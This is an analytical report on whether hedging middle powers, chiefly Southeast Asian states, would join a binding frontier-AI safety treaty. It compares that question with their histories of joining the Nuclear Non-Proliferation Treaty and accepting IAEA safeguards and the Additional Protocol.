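# Would hedging middle powers join a binding international AI safety regime?

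## What is a hedging middle power, and what would a binding AI safety regime ask of it?

In international relations, hedging means keeping useful ties with rival great powers while avoiding commitments that would bind a state to one of them. Most governments in Southeast Asia hedge between the United States and China, as do many in the Gulf and Central Asia. Almost none of these countries has a company that builds frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. But they do have land, electricity, data centres and chip factories, and an agreement to control the most capable AI would have to cover these.

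Pressure for such an agreement grew in the autumn of 2026. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Neither call created a legal duty. Whether hedging states would accept one depends partly on why they hedge and partly on what they would have to give up.

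### Hedging

The political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee, in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, defines hedging as insurance-seeking behaviour by a state that faces high stakes and high uncertainty. Such a state signals that it is not taking sides and spreads its economic and security ties across the competing powers so that no single power can coerce it. It also defers to a power on some matters and defies it on others, to have a fallback if relations sour. Malaysia, whose first defence white paper Kuik helped to write, is the standard example. It calls itself equidistant between Washington and Beijing, but Kuik points out in *Explaining Hedging* that it works much more closely with the United States on defence and has broader diplomatic and development ties with China.

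Scholars contrast hedging with two older concepts, balancing and bandwagoning, which Kuik and Jamil (2024) describe in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*. A state that balances resists a rising power by arming itself and allying with that power's opponent, while one that bandwagons accepts the rising power and aligns with it for profit or safety. Hedging falls between the two, and some hedging states are closer to one than the other. *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020) places Cambodia and Laos close to bandwagoning with China, and the Philippines close to balancing against it.

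Hedging is easily confused with neutrality, non-alignment and alliance. In the strict legal sense, a neutral state stays out of other states' wars and treats the belligerents alike. A hedging state may call itself neutral in peacetime while buying weapons from one power and borrowing money from the other. Non-alignment is a public doctrine of staying out of great-power blocs, but it is a limited guide to how states behave. The Philippines belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement and has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States since 1951. An alliance is a commitment to help defend another state, but an ally can still hedge. Kuik counts Thailand, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among the US allies that do.

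Scholars disagree about how broadly to define hedging. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, object that if any mixture of trade and military precaution counts, nearly every state hedges and the term explains nothing. They would reserve it for managing risks, meaning dangers that may not materialise, and use "balancing" for responses to a threat that a government already regards as serious. They also doubt that the definition should include the pursuit of gain, as Kuik's does. The motive matters for an AI agreement because a state that hedges for insurance will ask whether signing lowers its exposure to both great powers, while a state that hedges for profit will ask what it gets in return. Most governments probably ask both questions, with an emphasis that depends on the minister.

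According to Kuik, almost no government describes its own policy as hedging. Officials prefer "independent", "neutral" or, in Vietnam's case, "bamboo diplomacy". The word "hedging" sounds two-faced, and a government that says it is hedging against a country reveals that it doesn't trust that country. Evidence of hedging therefore has to come from behaviour, including which treaties a state joins, how long it takes to join them and what it lets inspectors see.

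States can also stop hedging. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, argues that international conditions mostly decide whether a state hedges and that domestic politics decides how. UKM's *New Publication*, his university's notice of the book, names the two conditions: how certain a state is about its main threat and how certain it is of its main ally's support. A government sure of both has little reason to keep its options open. If an AI treaty were negotiated in 2027, the set of hedging states might therefore differ from today's.

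### Which middle powers

"Middle power" is the looser of the two terms. Canadian officials put it forward during the negotiations that created the United Nations, to claim a role for countries below the great powers. *Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023) traces four definitions since then, based on a state's function in international institutions, its rank in material power, its behaviour, and whether it calls itself a middle power. Rank ought to be the most objective of these, but it doesn't match how the term is used. Canada and Australia, the classic cases, usually rank between 8th and 15th of 195 states, well above the middle, while Brazil, whose economy ranked 12th in 2022, has seldom been counted as a middle power. Robertson and Carr conclude that scholars should retire the term.

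Writers on AI still use the term "middle power", but for different countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is mainly about Europe, Japan and South Korea. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) prefers "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India. This report uses "middle power" in its plain sense, to mean a state with significant regional or economic weight that cannot set global rules alone.

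The main cases are six Southeast Asian states: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Two of them fit the category poorly. Singapore, a city of about six million people, qualifies as a middle power because of its wealth and technical skill rather than its size. The Philippines is a US treaty ally that Kuik classes as balancing against China rather than hedging. It is still a useful comparison, because if it joins and ratifies at about the same pace as Malaysia, hedging explains less than it seems to.

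Eight states outside the region provide comparisons that are not available within it. India has never joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). South Africa built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and Kazakhstan gave up the ones it inherited from the Soviet Union. Egypt has not joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. The other four states are Brazil, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

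### What joining a treaty involves

A treaty is a written agreement by which states intend to create legal rights and duties between themselves. Its status depends on that intention, not on its title, as the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. For example, the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty between Britain and China, whereas the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment only states aspirations. Most of what governments have agreed on AI is also aspirational. Lee's *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, a brief sponsored by Google, notes that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has welcomed a Chinese initiative on governing AI and adopted a joint statement with the United States, and that both contain few mandatory obligations.

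Joining a treaty usually takes two steps. A state first signs, which shows that it is willing to continue the process. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signatory must also refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state then ratifies, which makes the treaty's obligations legally binding on it. The interval gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary legislation. A state that never signed can often accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification but takes only one step. A hedging government can use the gap between signing and ratifying to show the treaty's sponsors goodwill immediately while putting off the obligations for years.

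Even then, the treaty may not take effect. A treaty enters into force on the terms set in its own text, commonly some time after a fixed number of states have ratified or acceded, and only for states that have consented, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022). Negotiators make a political choice when they set that number. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states and took effect in 1997. The 1996 nuclear test ban needs ratification by 44 named states, including India and Egypt, and is still not in force. An AI agreement that named the main data-centre hosts in the same way would give each of them a veto over its entry into force.

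Negotiators can also divide a treaty's obligations. In a framework convention, states agree on principles and institutions first and leave the detailed duties to later protocols, as they did for the ozone layer with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. An optional protocol lets willing states accept more obligations than the rest. Both arrangements suit states that want a say in the regime without taking on all its obligations.

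### What an AI agreement could require

No binding treaty on frontier AI exists, and the official proposals for what one might contain are modest. Guterres asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested that countries might start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A fuller agreement could add duties to report large training runs and admit inspectors, as well as limits on AI chip transfers.

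The burden of these duties would be very uneven. Testing before release is a small burden for a country where nobody releases frontier models, and incident reporting is mostly paperwork. Data centre operators would have to report training runs, and the host government would have to compel them to do so. Inspection and chip limits would be the most burdensome, since they affect sovereignty and trade.

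*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft and shows how far such duties could go. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability could well cause human extinction. The draft sets limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors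 would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and states outside the agreement could not buy them. Scher and colleagues concede that few governments are close to accepting this, and they propose to reach it in stages. The draft is still useful as an outer limit, because a milder agreement would probably use the same tools.

The draft would greatly affect Indonesia, which has no frontier developer. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) describes a campus on the island of Batam that will run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027. An Australian firm will operate it and a Singapore-based company is helping to develop it, while Indonesia supplies the land and power. An H100 performs very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second in training. Even if the Batam chips were no faster, the whole campus could pass the 10<sup>24</sup>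 limit in under two hours.

Indonesia is a host state in this sense because it has large AI data centres on its territory, whoever owns or uses them, and any inspection there would need its consent. Other states matter because of their role in the chip trade. Malaysia accounts for 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, and Wong and colleagues add that some ASEAN countries have tried to exploit loopholes in export controls on chips. There is also a risk that a developer facing a strict limit at home could rent computing power in a country that had not joined, or move its staff there, much as companies move profits to tax havens.

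Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect nearly all other states to follow a joint American and Chinese lead, some of them reluctantly, because of the two countries' influence, the offer of security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions where those fail. For hedging states, the best evidence for or against this prediction is what they did when the great powers asked them to give up other dangerous technologies.

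### Why nuclear and chemical treaties are the comparison

Like AI, nuclear and chemical technology have civilian uses that most countries want and military uses that they fear. Both are covered by treaties with near-universal membership and standing inspectorates, so the governments that would face an AI agreement have already decided whether to let inspectors in. Biological weapons are a poorer guide because their treaty has no formal verification, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. Politicians also draw the nuclear comparison. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres called for regulating AI much as the world regulates nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on that of the NPT.

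Some parts of the nuclear and chemical regimes carry over fairly well to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines accounts of declared nuclear material with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The chemical regime's control over precursors, the ingredients of a weapon, resembles control over chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes this comparison and discusses the limits of both the nuclear and chemical analogies. One limit is that the IAEA depends on its members' consent and cannot enforce anything by itself. Hedging states will also notice a feature described in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which is that the nuclear and chemical bodies both represent a wide membership but reserve extra or permanent powers for technically advanced states.

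AI still differs greatly from nuclear technology. A trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, which is not true of enriched uranium. Private companies lead the work, so a government would be accepting duties on behalf of firms that it may neither own nor understand. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and their draft requires no monitoring below that level. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent test that would reveal a harmful AI system in advance. The nuclear comparison holds up much better for chips, which are expensive, specialised,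 and needed by the thousand to train a frontier model.

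## How did hedging states join, delay or refuse the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Joining the NPT meant renouncing nuclear weapons and admitting inspectors while a few great powers kept their arsenals. All of today's hedging states except India eventually accepted these terms, but several took a decade or more.

### The bargain

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

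Non-nuclear members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use (Article III). A state joining late must open safeguards talks with the IAEA by the day it deposits its ratification, and the resulting agreement must take effect within 18 months (treaty text reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to civilian nuclear energy and requires members that can help others develop it to do so, with regard for the needs of poorer countries. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Neither Article IV nor Article VI has a deadline or an inspectorate.

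Article III of the treaty also allowed members to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states that had not joined, as long as the material went under safeguards. Suppliers at first interpreted the safeguards requirement narrowly, so a government outside the treaty could buy a reactor by accepting inspection of that reactor alone. Under Article X, a majority of the parties would decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed time.

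### Who joined, and when

The dates below follow the Dutch government's register, Overheid.nl's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, except for Indonesia's signature. The register gives 27 February 1970, but this section uses 2 March, the date in the US government's list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and in Indonesia's ratification law. For Thailand, the register gives 1972 as the year it joined, while the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* gives 1977.

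| State | Signed | Ratified or acceded (a) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | 1 July 1968 | 20 February 1970 | 1 year 7 months |
| Malaysia | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 1 year 8 months |
| Cambodia | – | 2 June 1972 (a) | – |
| Philippines | 1 July 1968 | 5 October 1972 | 4 years 3 months |
| Thailand | – | 7 December 1972 (a) | – |
| Singapore | 5 February 1970 | 10 March 1976 | 6 years 1 month |
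| Indonesia | 2 March 1970 | 12 July 1979 | 9 years 4 months |
| Vietnam | – | 14 June 1982 (a) | – |
| Brunei | – | 26 March 1985 (a) | – |
| Myanmar | – | 2 December 1992 (a) | – |
| Timor-Leste | – | 5 May 2003 (a) | – |
| Egypt | 1 July 1968 | 26 February 1981 | 12 years 7 months |
| South Africa | – | 10 July 1991 (a) | – |
| Argentina | – | 10 February 1995 (a) | – |
| Brazil | – | 18 September 1998 (a) | – |
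| India | – | – | – |

Among the other comparison states, Türkiye signed the treaty in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1980, while Saudi Arabia (1988), Kazakhstan (1994) and the United Arab Emirates (1995) acceded without having signed.

Hedging does not predict these dates well. The Philippines, a US treaty ally, took more than twice as long to ratify as Malaysia, although in 1970 Malaysia still had a defence agreement with Britain and did not yet hedge as it does now. West Germany, Italy and Japan, all US allies, took between five and six and a half years. How much a state had to give up is a better guide. Malaysia had no reactor when it ratified, whereas Indonesia, Egypt and the Philippines each had one. Singapore is an exception, since it had no reactor and still took six years.

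### India's refusal

India objects to the treaty's rule that only states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. China qualifies because it tested its first bomb in 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons and opening all its nuclear material to inspectors, while China kept its arsenal. Indian governments have called this nuclear apartheid. They regard the inequality as permanent in practice because Article VI, which commits parties to negotiate disarmament, has no deadline.

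Many governments that joined agreed with much of this. Japan declared on signing that the treaty's discrimination should eventually disappear through the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Argentina, on acceding, complained of an "imbalance" against countries that had renounced such weapons. The best argument for joining anyway is that an unequal treaty can still make its weaker members safer, since each gains when its neighbours also renounce the bomb. Indonesia's government reasoned this way in the official explanation of its ratification law, *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 8 Tahun 1978* (1978), warning that owning nuclear weapons does not always make a country safer and can invite suspicion. Defenders of the cut-off date add that a later one would have rewarded governments for testing. The United States and Britain also offered to put their own civilian plants under safeguards,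 which answered the complaint that inspection would handicap only their competitors.

The treaty's limits on neighbouring states gave Indonesia a strong reason to join. They gave India a much weaker one, because its most powerful neighbour, China, is one of the five states allowed to keep their nuclear weapons. The decision to join therefore depends mainly on whether the states a government fears most would be bound by the same rules. India has also lost less by staying out than the treaty's supporters hoped, because a later deal with the United States gave it access to civilian nuclear trade without membership.

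### What India's test changed

India tested its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, used declassified documents to trace the test's effects on Italy, Japan and South Korea, which had signed but not ratified the treaty.

At first the test helped the treaty's opponents. The director of Japan's Nuclear Materials Control Center told American diplomats that no politician would have openly favoured keeping a nuclear option two months earlier, but that this position was now commonplace on the right of the ruling party. In Italy, senior foreign ministry officials tried to delay or avoid ratification.

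India's 1974 nuclear test also reversed American policy. In 1969 President Nixon had ruled out pressing other countries to join the treaty, and in 1972 he hinted to Japan's prime minister that Japan might take its time to keep its potential enemies worried. Five days after the test, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a policy review. By August officials were discussing whether to make nuclear supplies depend on treaty membership. They then let Italy and Japan understand that their access to fuel and credit would be more secure if they joined.

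Canada, whose technology had helped India make its nuclear device, told Italy that it would consider selling uranium only after Italy ratified the treaty. In January 1975 it told South Korea that it would export a reactor only on the same condition. South Korea ratified in April 1975, Italy in May and Japan in June 1976. Italy's prime minister, Aldo Moro, said privately that Western uranium suppliers had made the condition clear to his country. Many scholars credit American pressure for South Korea's decision, but O'Mahoney shows that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify by late February, before the US Senate took up a proposal in March to withhold a reactor loan.

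These findings conflict with earlier statistical work by Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that NPT members were on average no more likely than other states to receive civilian nuclear technology. O'Mahoney suggests that both can be true, because when a threat to cut off supplies works, the state ratifies, the supplier never carries out the threat, and the data don't record it. That is plausible, but three cases cannot show how often it happened. All three countries were also US allies that relied on Western suppliers, which gave the threats unusual force. Even after ratifying, South Korea continued its secret weapons programme until December 1976.

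### Indonesia's nine years

In July 1965 President Sukarno predicted that Indonesia would soon build a nuclear bomb, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington. His successor, Suharto, dropped the idea and accepted IAEA safeguards.

Indonesia signed the NPT three days before it entered into force on 5 March 1970. After that date a state could join only by acceding, so signing in time kept open the slower route of signing first and ratifying later. In a statement reproduced in the US list, the government said that its signature was "not to be taken in any way as a decision to ratify".

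Indonesia wanted its security questions settled first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had promised to help any member that suffered a nuclear attack, but Indonesia asked for guarantees that would prevent one. It also argued that the treaty could work only if every country joined, and China and France had not. Finally, it did not want safeguards to hold back its economic development.

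Indonesia got little of this before it ratified. China and France did not join the treaty until 1992. In 1978 the three nuclear powers inside the treaty each announced limits on using nuclear weapons against states that had none. These announcements may have eased Indonesia's worries, but its ratification declaration does not mention them.

By then Indonesia's government had shifted its emphasis from security to development. When parliament approved ratification in December 1978, the official explanation noted that about 111 states had already ratified and that the government hoped for easier access to peaceful nuclear technology. When it deposited the ratification the following July, the government said that it needed help from advanced nuclear countries and reminded them of their duties under Article IV. It also said that the nuclear powers should honour Article VI just as non-nuclear states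 honoured Article II. Gibbons (2022), in *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, considers American diplomacy decisive in Indonesia, as in Egypt, Japan and Cuba. Indonesia's own documents cannot settle the matter, since a non-aligned government would be unlikely to say publicly that Washington had persuaded it.

The technology Indonesia hoped for arrived only in part. NTI's *Indonesia* lists three research reactors and no nuclear power plant.

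### Egypt's twelve years

Egypt signed the treaty on the day it opened, 1 July 1968, but delayed ratifying it because Israel had not signed. Egypt had considered nuclear weapons of its own. *Egypt's Nuclear Program* (Gregory, 1995) cites reports that it asked the Soviet Union for nuclear arms in 1965 and China in 1967, and that both refused. Egypt thought a weapons programme of its own too expensive, at an estimated $400 million, according to a report at the time by JTA, a Jewish news agency.

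For several years Egypt lost little by staying outside the treaty. In 1974 the United States offered reactors to both Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified, and Japanese opponents of the treaty cited the offer as proof that a country could get nuclear supplies without joining. The United States then began to demand safeguards on every nuclear facility in the buyer's territory, and in the late 1970s it added conditions that Egypt rejected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Egypt*. Multinational Monitor's *Egypt Moves into Nuclear Arena* (1981) reported that talks with the American company Westinghouse over two power reactors stopped in 1979 because Egypt would not accept US inspection requirements.

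Egypt badly needed electricity. After a review of its energy needs, parliament recommended joining whatever agreements would secure nuclear technology, and Egypt ratified the treaty on 26 February 1981. The Westinghouse talks resumed in March. In June, Egypt and the United States signed a cooperation agreement covering about 2,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. The safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect a year later, within the 18-month limit.

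Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian ambassador, later gave a second reason for Egypt's ratification. In December 1980 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus, with Israel taking part, a resolution on making the Middle East a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which Egypt had campaigned for since 1974. The *Letter dated 26 February 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt* (United Nations, 1981) presented ratification as a contribution to the zone. The resolution did not commit Israel to joining the NPT, so it probably mattered less than the reactors, but it let Egypt ratify without seeming to abandon its demand. Egypt had also changed its alignment during the wait, from Soviet arms client to recipient of American aid.

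In its ratification statement, which appears in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Egypt expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the two superpowers over disarmament. It also rejected the Security Council's 1968 promise of help after a nuclear attack, saying it was not a genuine guarantee.

Membership then disappointed Egypt. In June 1981 Israel, which had not joined the treaty, bombed a reactor in Iraq, a treaty member. The US Export-Import Bank refused to finance the American bids for Egypt's first nuclear power plant, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 made the public and the government wary. Egypt cancelled the tender in 1987. Egyptian officials blamed suppliers' export restrictions, but Gregory finds that lack of money, weak political support and safety fears mattered much more. His explanation fits the record better, since the United States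 had agreed to sell. Egypt finally contracted for a plant in 2015, with Russia's state nuclear company (Taha 2021, *Egypt's Quest for a Nuclear Future*).

### The 1995 extension

The 25-year clause gave dissatisfied members another chance to bargain. The United States wanted to make the treaty permanent, and *The Hard-Fought Battle for NPT Extension* (Gibbons, 2022) describes a great US effort to persuade every other member. The chief US negotiator, Thomas Graham, toured capitals partly to obtain firm national positions, because ambassadors at the UN usually had wide freedom to decide for themselves, according to *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw, 2022), a review of Gibbons's book.

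Egypt would not support permanent extension of the treaty unless Israel joined, according to the Washington Institute's *Extending the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* (1995), published two months before the conference. Indonesia, which then chaired the Non-Aligned Movement, and about a dozen other states proposed extending the treaty for successive 25-year periods, with a conference at the end of each, which would have kept the nuclear powers answerable for disarmament. South Africa, which had joined the treaty only in 1991, accepted permanent extension but wanted written disarmament goals and stronger five-yearly reviews. Its position split the movement, whose ministers had failed to agree on a common position at Bandung in April.

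The critics had less leverage than they seemed to, because Article X required only a majority and more than 100 of the 178 parties had sponsored a Canadian proposal for permanent extension. But a contested vote would have left the treaty with a large and resentful minority, so its supporters made concessions to avoid one. On 11 May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely by acclamation (Steinberg 1996, *Middle East Peace and the NPT Extension Decision*).

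South Africa obtained most of what it asked for. The members agreed to more thorough reviews and adopted principles that included a nuclear test ban by 1996, talks on ending the production of bomb material, and continued cuts in arsenals. Indonesia did not get its fixed periods, but the principles touched on its old concern about security by suggesting that the nuclear powers might make binding promises to non-nuclear members. Egypt got a separate resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia. The resolution, which did not name Israel, called on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty and supported a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

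Much of this remains undelivered. The test ban is not in force, negotiations on bomb material have not begun, and no treaty contains the security promises. Israel is still outside the NPT. In 2010 the members agreed to hold a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012, but it never took place, and Israel has stayed away from the UN talks that began in 2019. Egypt was still asking for the zone in September 2025, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

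### What was left to bargain with

Once members had agreed to make the treaty permanent, a disappointed state could no longer threaten to let it lapse. A member could still withdraw on three months' notice, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and no hedging state would want to follow its example.

Egypt has responded by withholding further commitments. In 1996 it signed the test ban treaty and the treaty creating an African nuclear-weapon-free zone, but the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Egypt* lists both as unratified. It has also refused the Additional Protocol, citing Israel's absence from the NPT. Egypt can also apply pressure at review conferences, because they adopt their final documents by consensus. During the 2010 review, the Stimson Center, an American think tank, worried that Egypt might rally Arab states and hold the whole treaty hostage over Israel.

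Indonesia put off ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for years while the United States did the same. In 2010 it stopped waiting, and one of those involved told The Jakarta Post (2010) that "there was no point in delaying it" and that American decisions should not steer Indonesian policy. Parliament approved ratification in 2011. Ratifying won Indonesia credit as a supporter of disarmament but no American concession, since the United States has still not ratified.

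Indonesia's defeated 1995 proposal is probably the part of this history that would most interest a hedging government in AI talks. Renewal every few years would let it hold something back until it received the chips or models it had been offered, or until disarmament-style promises were kept. The great powers would want a permanent agreement, as they did in 1995, and a government that remembers Egypt's experience is likely to ask them to deliver before it accepts one.

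## Why did some accept intrusive nuclear inspection while others held out?

Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must accept basic safeguards. Since 1997 the IAEA has also offered the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors more information and wider access. The Protocol is optional, so a government's response to it is better evidence of its attitude to inspection than NPT membership. Ten of ASEAN's eleven members have signed the Protocol and seven have brought it into force. Egypt and Brazil have refused to sign.

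### What basic safeguards check

Basic safeguards work like an audit. A government measures the nuclear material that its facilities receive, produce, ship or lose and reports the totals to the IAEA, as NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains. Inspectors compare the reports with what they find, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to detect quickly whether a state has diverted roughly enough for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

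On routine visits, inspectors go only to agreed points inside declared facilities. If the IAEA suspects that a declaration is incomplete, it can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it cannot force its way in. North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

Many states have almost nothing to audit, so the IAEA devised the small quantities protocol for them. It suspends most of these rules while a state's holdings stay below set limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium. The original 1974 text did not require an initial report and gave the IAEA no right to inspect, so the agency could not confirm that a state still qualified. In 2005 the IAEA's board revised the text to restore the report and the right to inspect, and barred states planning a reactor from using the protocol.

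Each state had to agree to the change. In June 2025, 86 states had the revised small quantities protocol and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about those 13. Saudi Arabia, which plans to introduce nuclear power, gave up its protocol only in 2024. Malaysia had long been ineligible for one because it had operated a research reactor since 1982. The IAEA wrote to Malaysia about this in November 2016, and Malaysia agreed in November 2018, according to an IAEA record.

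### What Iraq hid

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a huge secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Pre-war estimates had put Iraq at least four or five years from producing enough material for a bomb, but the programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected (Hirsch, 2004).

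Better bookkeeping would not have exposed the secret programme. Such a programme is quite likely to have no obvious link to the declared one, as NTI points out, so an auditor could account for all the declared material and still miss it. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which it expected to take two years. It could adopt some measures under its existing powers, but others, including access to new places, needed a new legal agreement. The IAEA's board approved a model text for that agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997.

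Findlay's *Looking Back* compares the history of safeguards to a theory of evolution in which long periods of little change end in sudden shocks, and counts India's 1974 test and Iraq among the shocks. If AI inspection develops the same way, states may first agree to a mild version and face demands for a stricter one after an incident.

Many non-nuclear states criticised the Protocol during negotiations because it called for them to accept more inspection while the five nuclear powers had to accept none. The United States agreed in 1998 to conclude a protocol of its own, partly as a gesture of goodwill, according to UNIDIR's *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* (2023). But the American version lets the government exclude anything that bears on national security, and it did not take effect until January 2009.

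### What the Protocol adds

Under the Protocol, a government must report not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, the buildings on each nuclear site, research on the fuel cycle, plans for the next ten years, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Much of this information comes from private companies and universities.

Inspectors also gain "complementary access", which lets them visit any place on a nuclear site and other locations the state has declared, normally on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can ask to visit any other location to take environmental samples, usually swabs of dust, which can reveal traces of enrichment or reprocessing years after the work stopped. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. Sampling across a wide area requires the IAEA board's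 approval and consultation with the state, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021).

A government can also stall an inspection by delaying visas. Under the Protocol, a state must issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, and it has one month to do so, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The Protocol also protects the inspected state. The IAEA may not check declarations mechanically or systematically, and a state can cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Accepting the Protocol can also lead to fewer routine inspections. The IAEA can reduce them once it has found no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity and drawn a "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It had drawn that conclusion for 75 states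 by June 2026 and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

### How Southeast Asia responded

The dates below come from the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), which lists the status of the protocols at the end of 2024. In June 2026 the European Union welcomed protocols that had entered into force since then, none of them in an ASEAN state.

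| State | Signed | In force | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 30 September 1997 | 26 February 2010 | 12.4 |
| Indonesia | 29 September 1999 | 29 September 1999 | 0 |
| Singapore | 22 September 2005 | 31 March 2008 | 2.5 |
| Thailand | 22 September 2005 | 17 November 2017 | 12.2 |
| Malaysia | 22 November 2005 | – | over 20 |
| Vietnam | 10 August 2007 | 17 September 2012 | 5.1 |
| Timor-Leste | 6 October 2009 | 25 September 2024 | 15.0 |
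| Myanmar | 17 September 2013 | – | over 12 |
| Laos | 5 November 2014 | – | over 11 |
| Cambodia | 3 February 2015 | 24 April 2015 | 0.2 |
| Brunei | – | – | – |

Alignment with a great power predicts these lags badly. The Philippines and Thailand, both US treaty allies, took more than twelve years, while Cambodia, which leans towards China, took 80 days. How quickly a state ratified the NPT is also a weak predictor. Indonesia needed nine years to ratify that treaty but brought the Protocol into force nine days after the IAEA's board approved its text. Malaysia ratified the NPT in under two years and has still not ratified the Protocol.

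Long lags between signing a Protocol and bringing it into force are common elsewhere too. The United States took more than ten years, and most European Union members at the time took over five. Among the comparison states outside the region, South Africa brought its Protocol into force on the day it signed, in 2002, and Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates took between one and a little over three years. India took five, but its Protocol supplements an agreement that covers only the facilities India chooses to put under safeguards.

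### Indonesia's early acceptance

The model Protocol lets a state choose whether its obligations begin on signature or after it tells the IAEA that it has met its own legal requirements. Indonesia chose signature, so it skipped the stage at which other governments stalled.

Indonesia could accept intrusive inspection partly because its institutions were ready. It had passed a nuclear energy law in 1997 and created a separate regulator, BAPETEN, in 1998. The country also had few secrets to protect, since its research reactors were already under safeguards. The IAEA has since drawn the broader conclusion for Indonesia, and it is among the countries with reduced routine inspections, according to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026).

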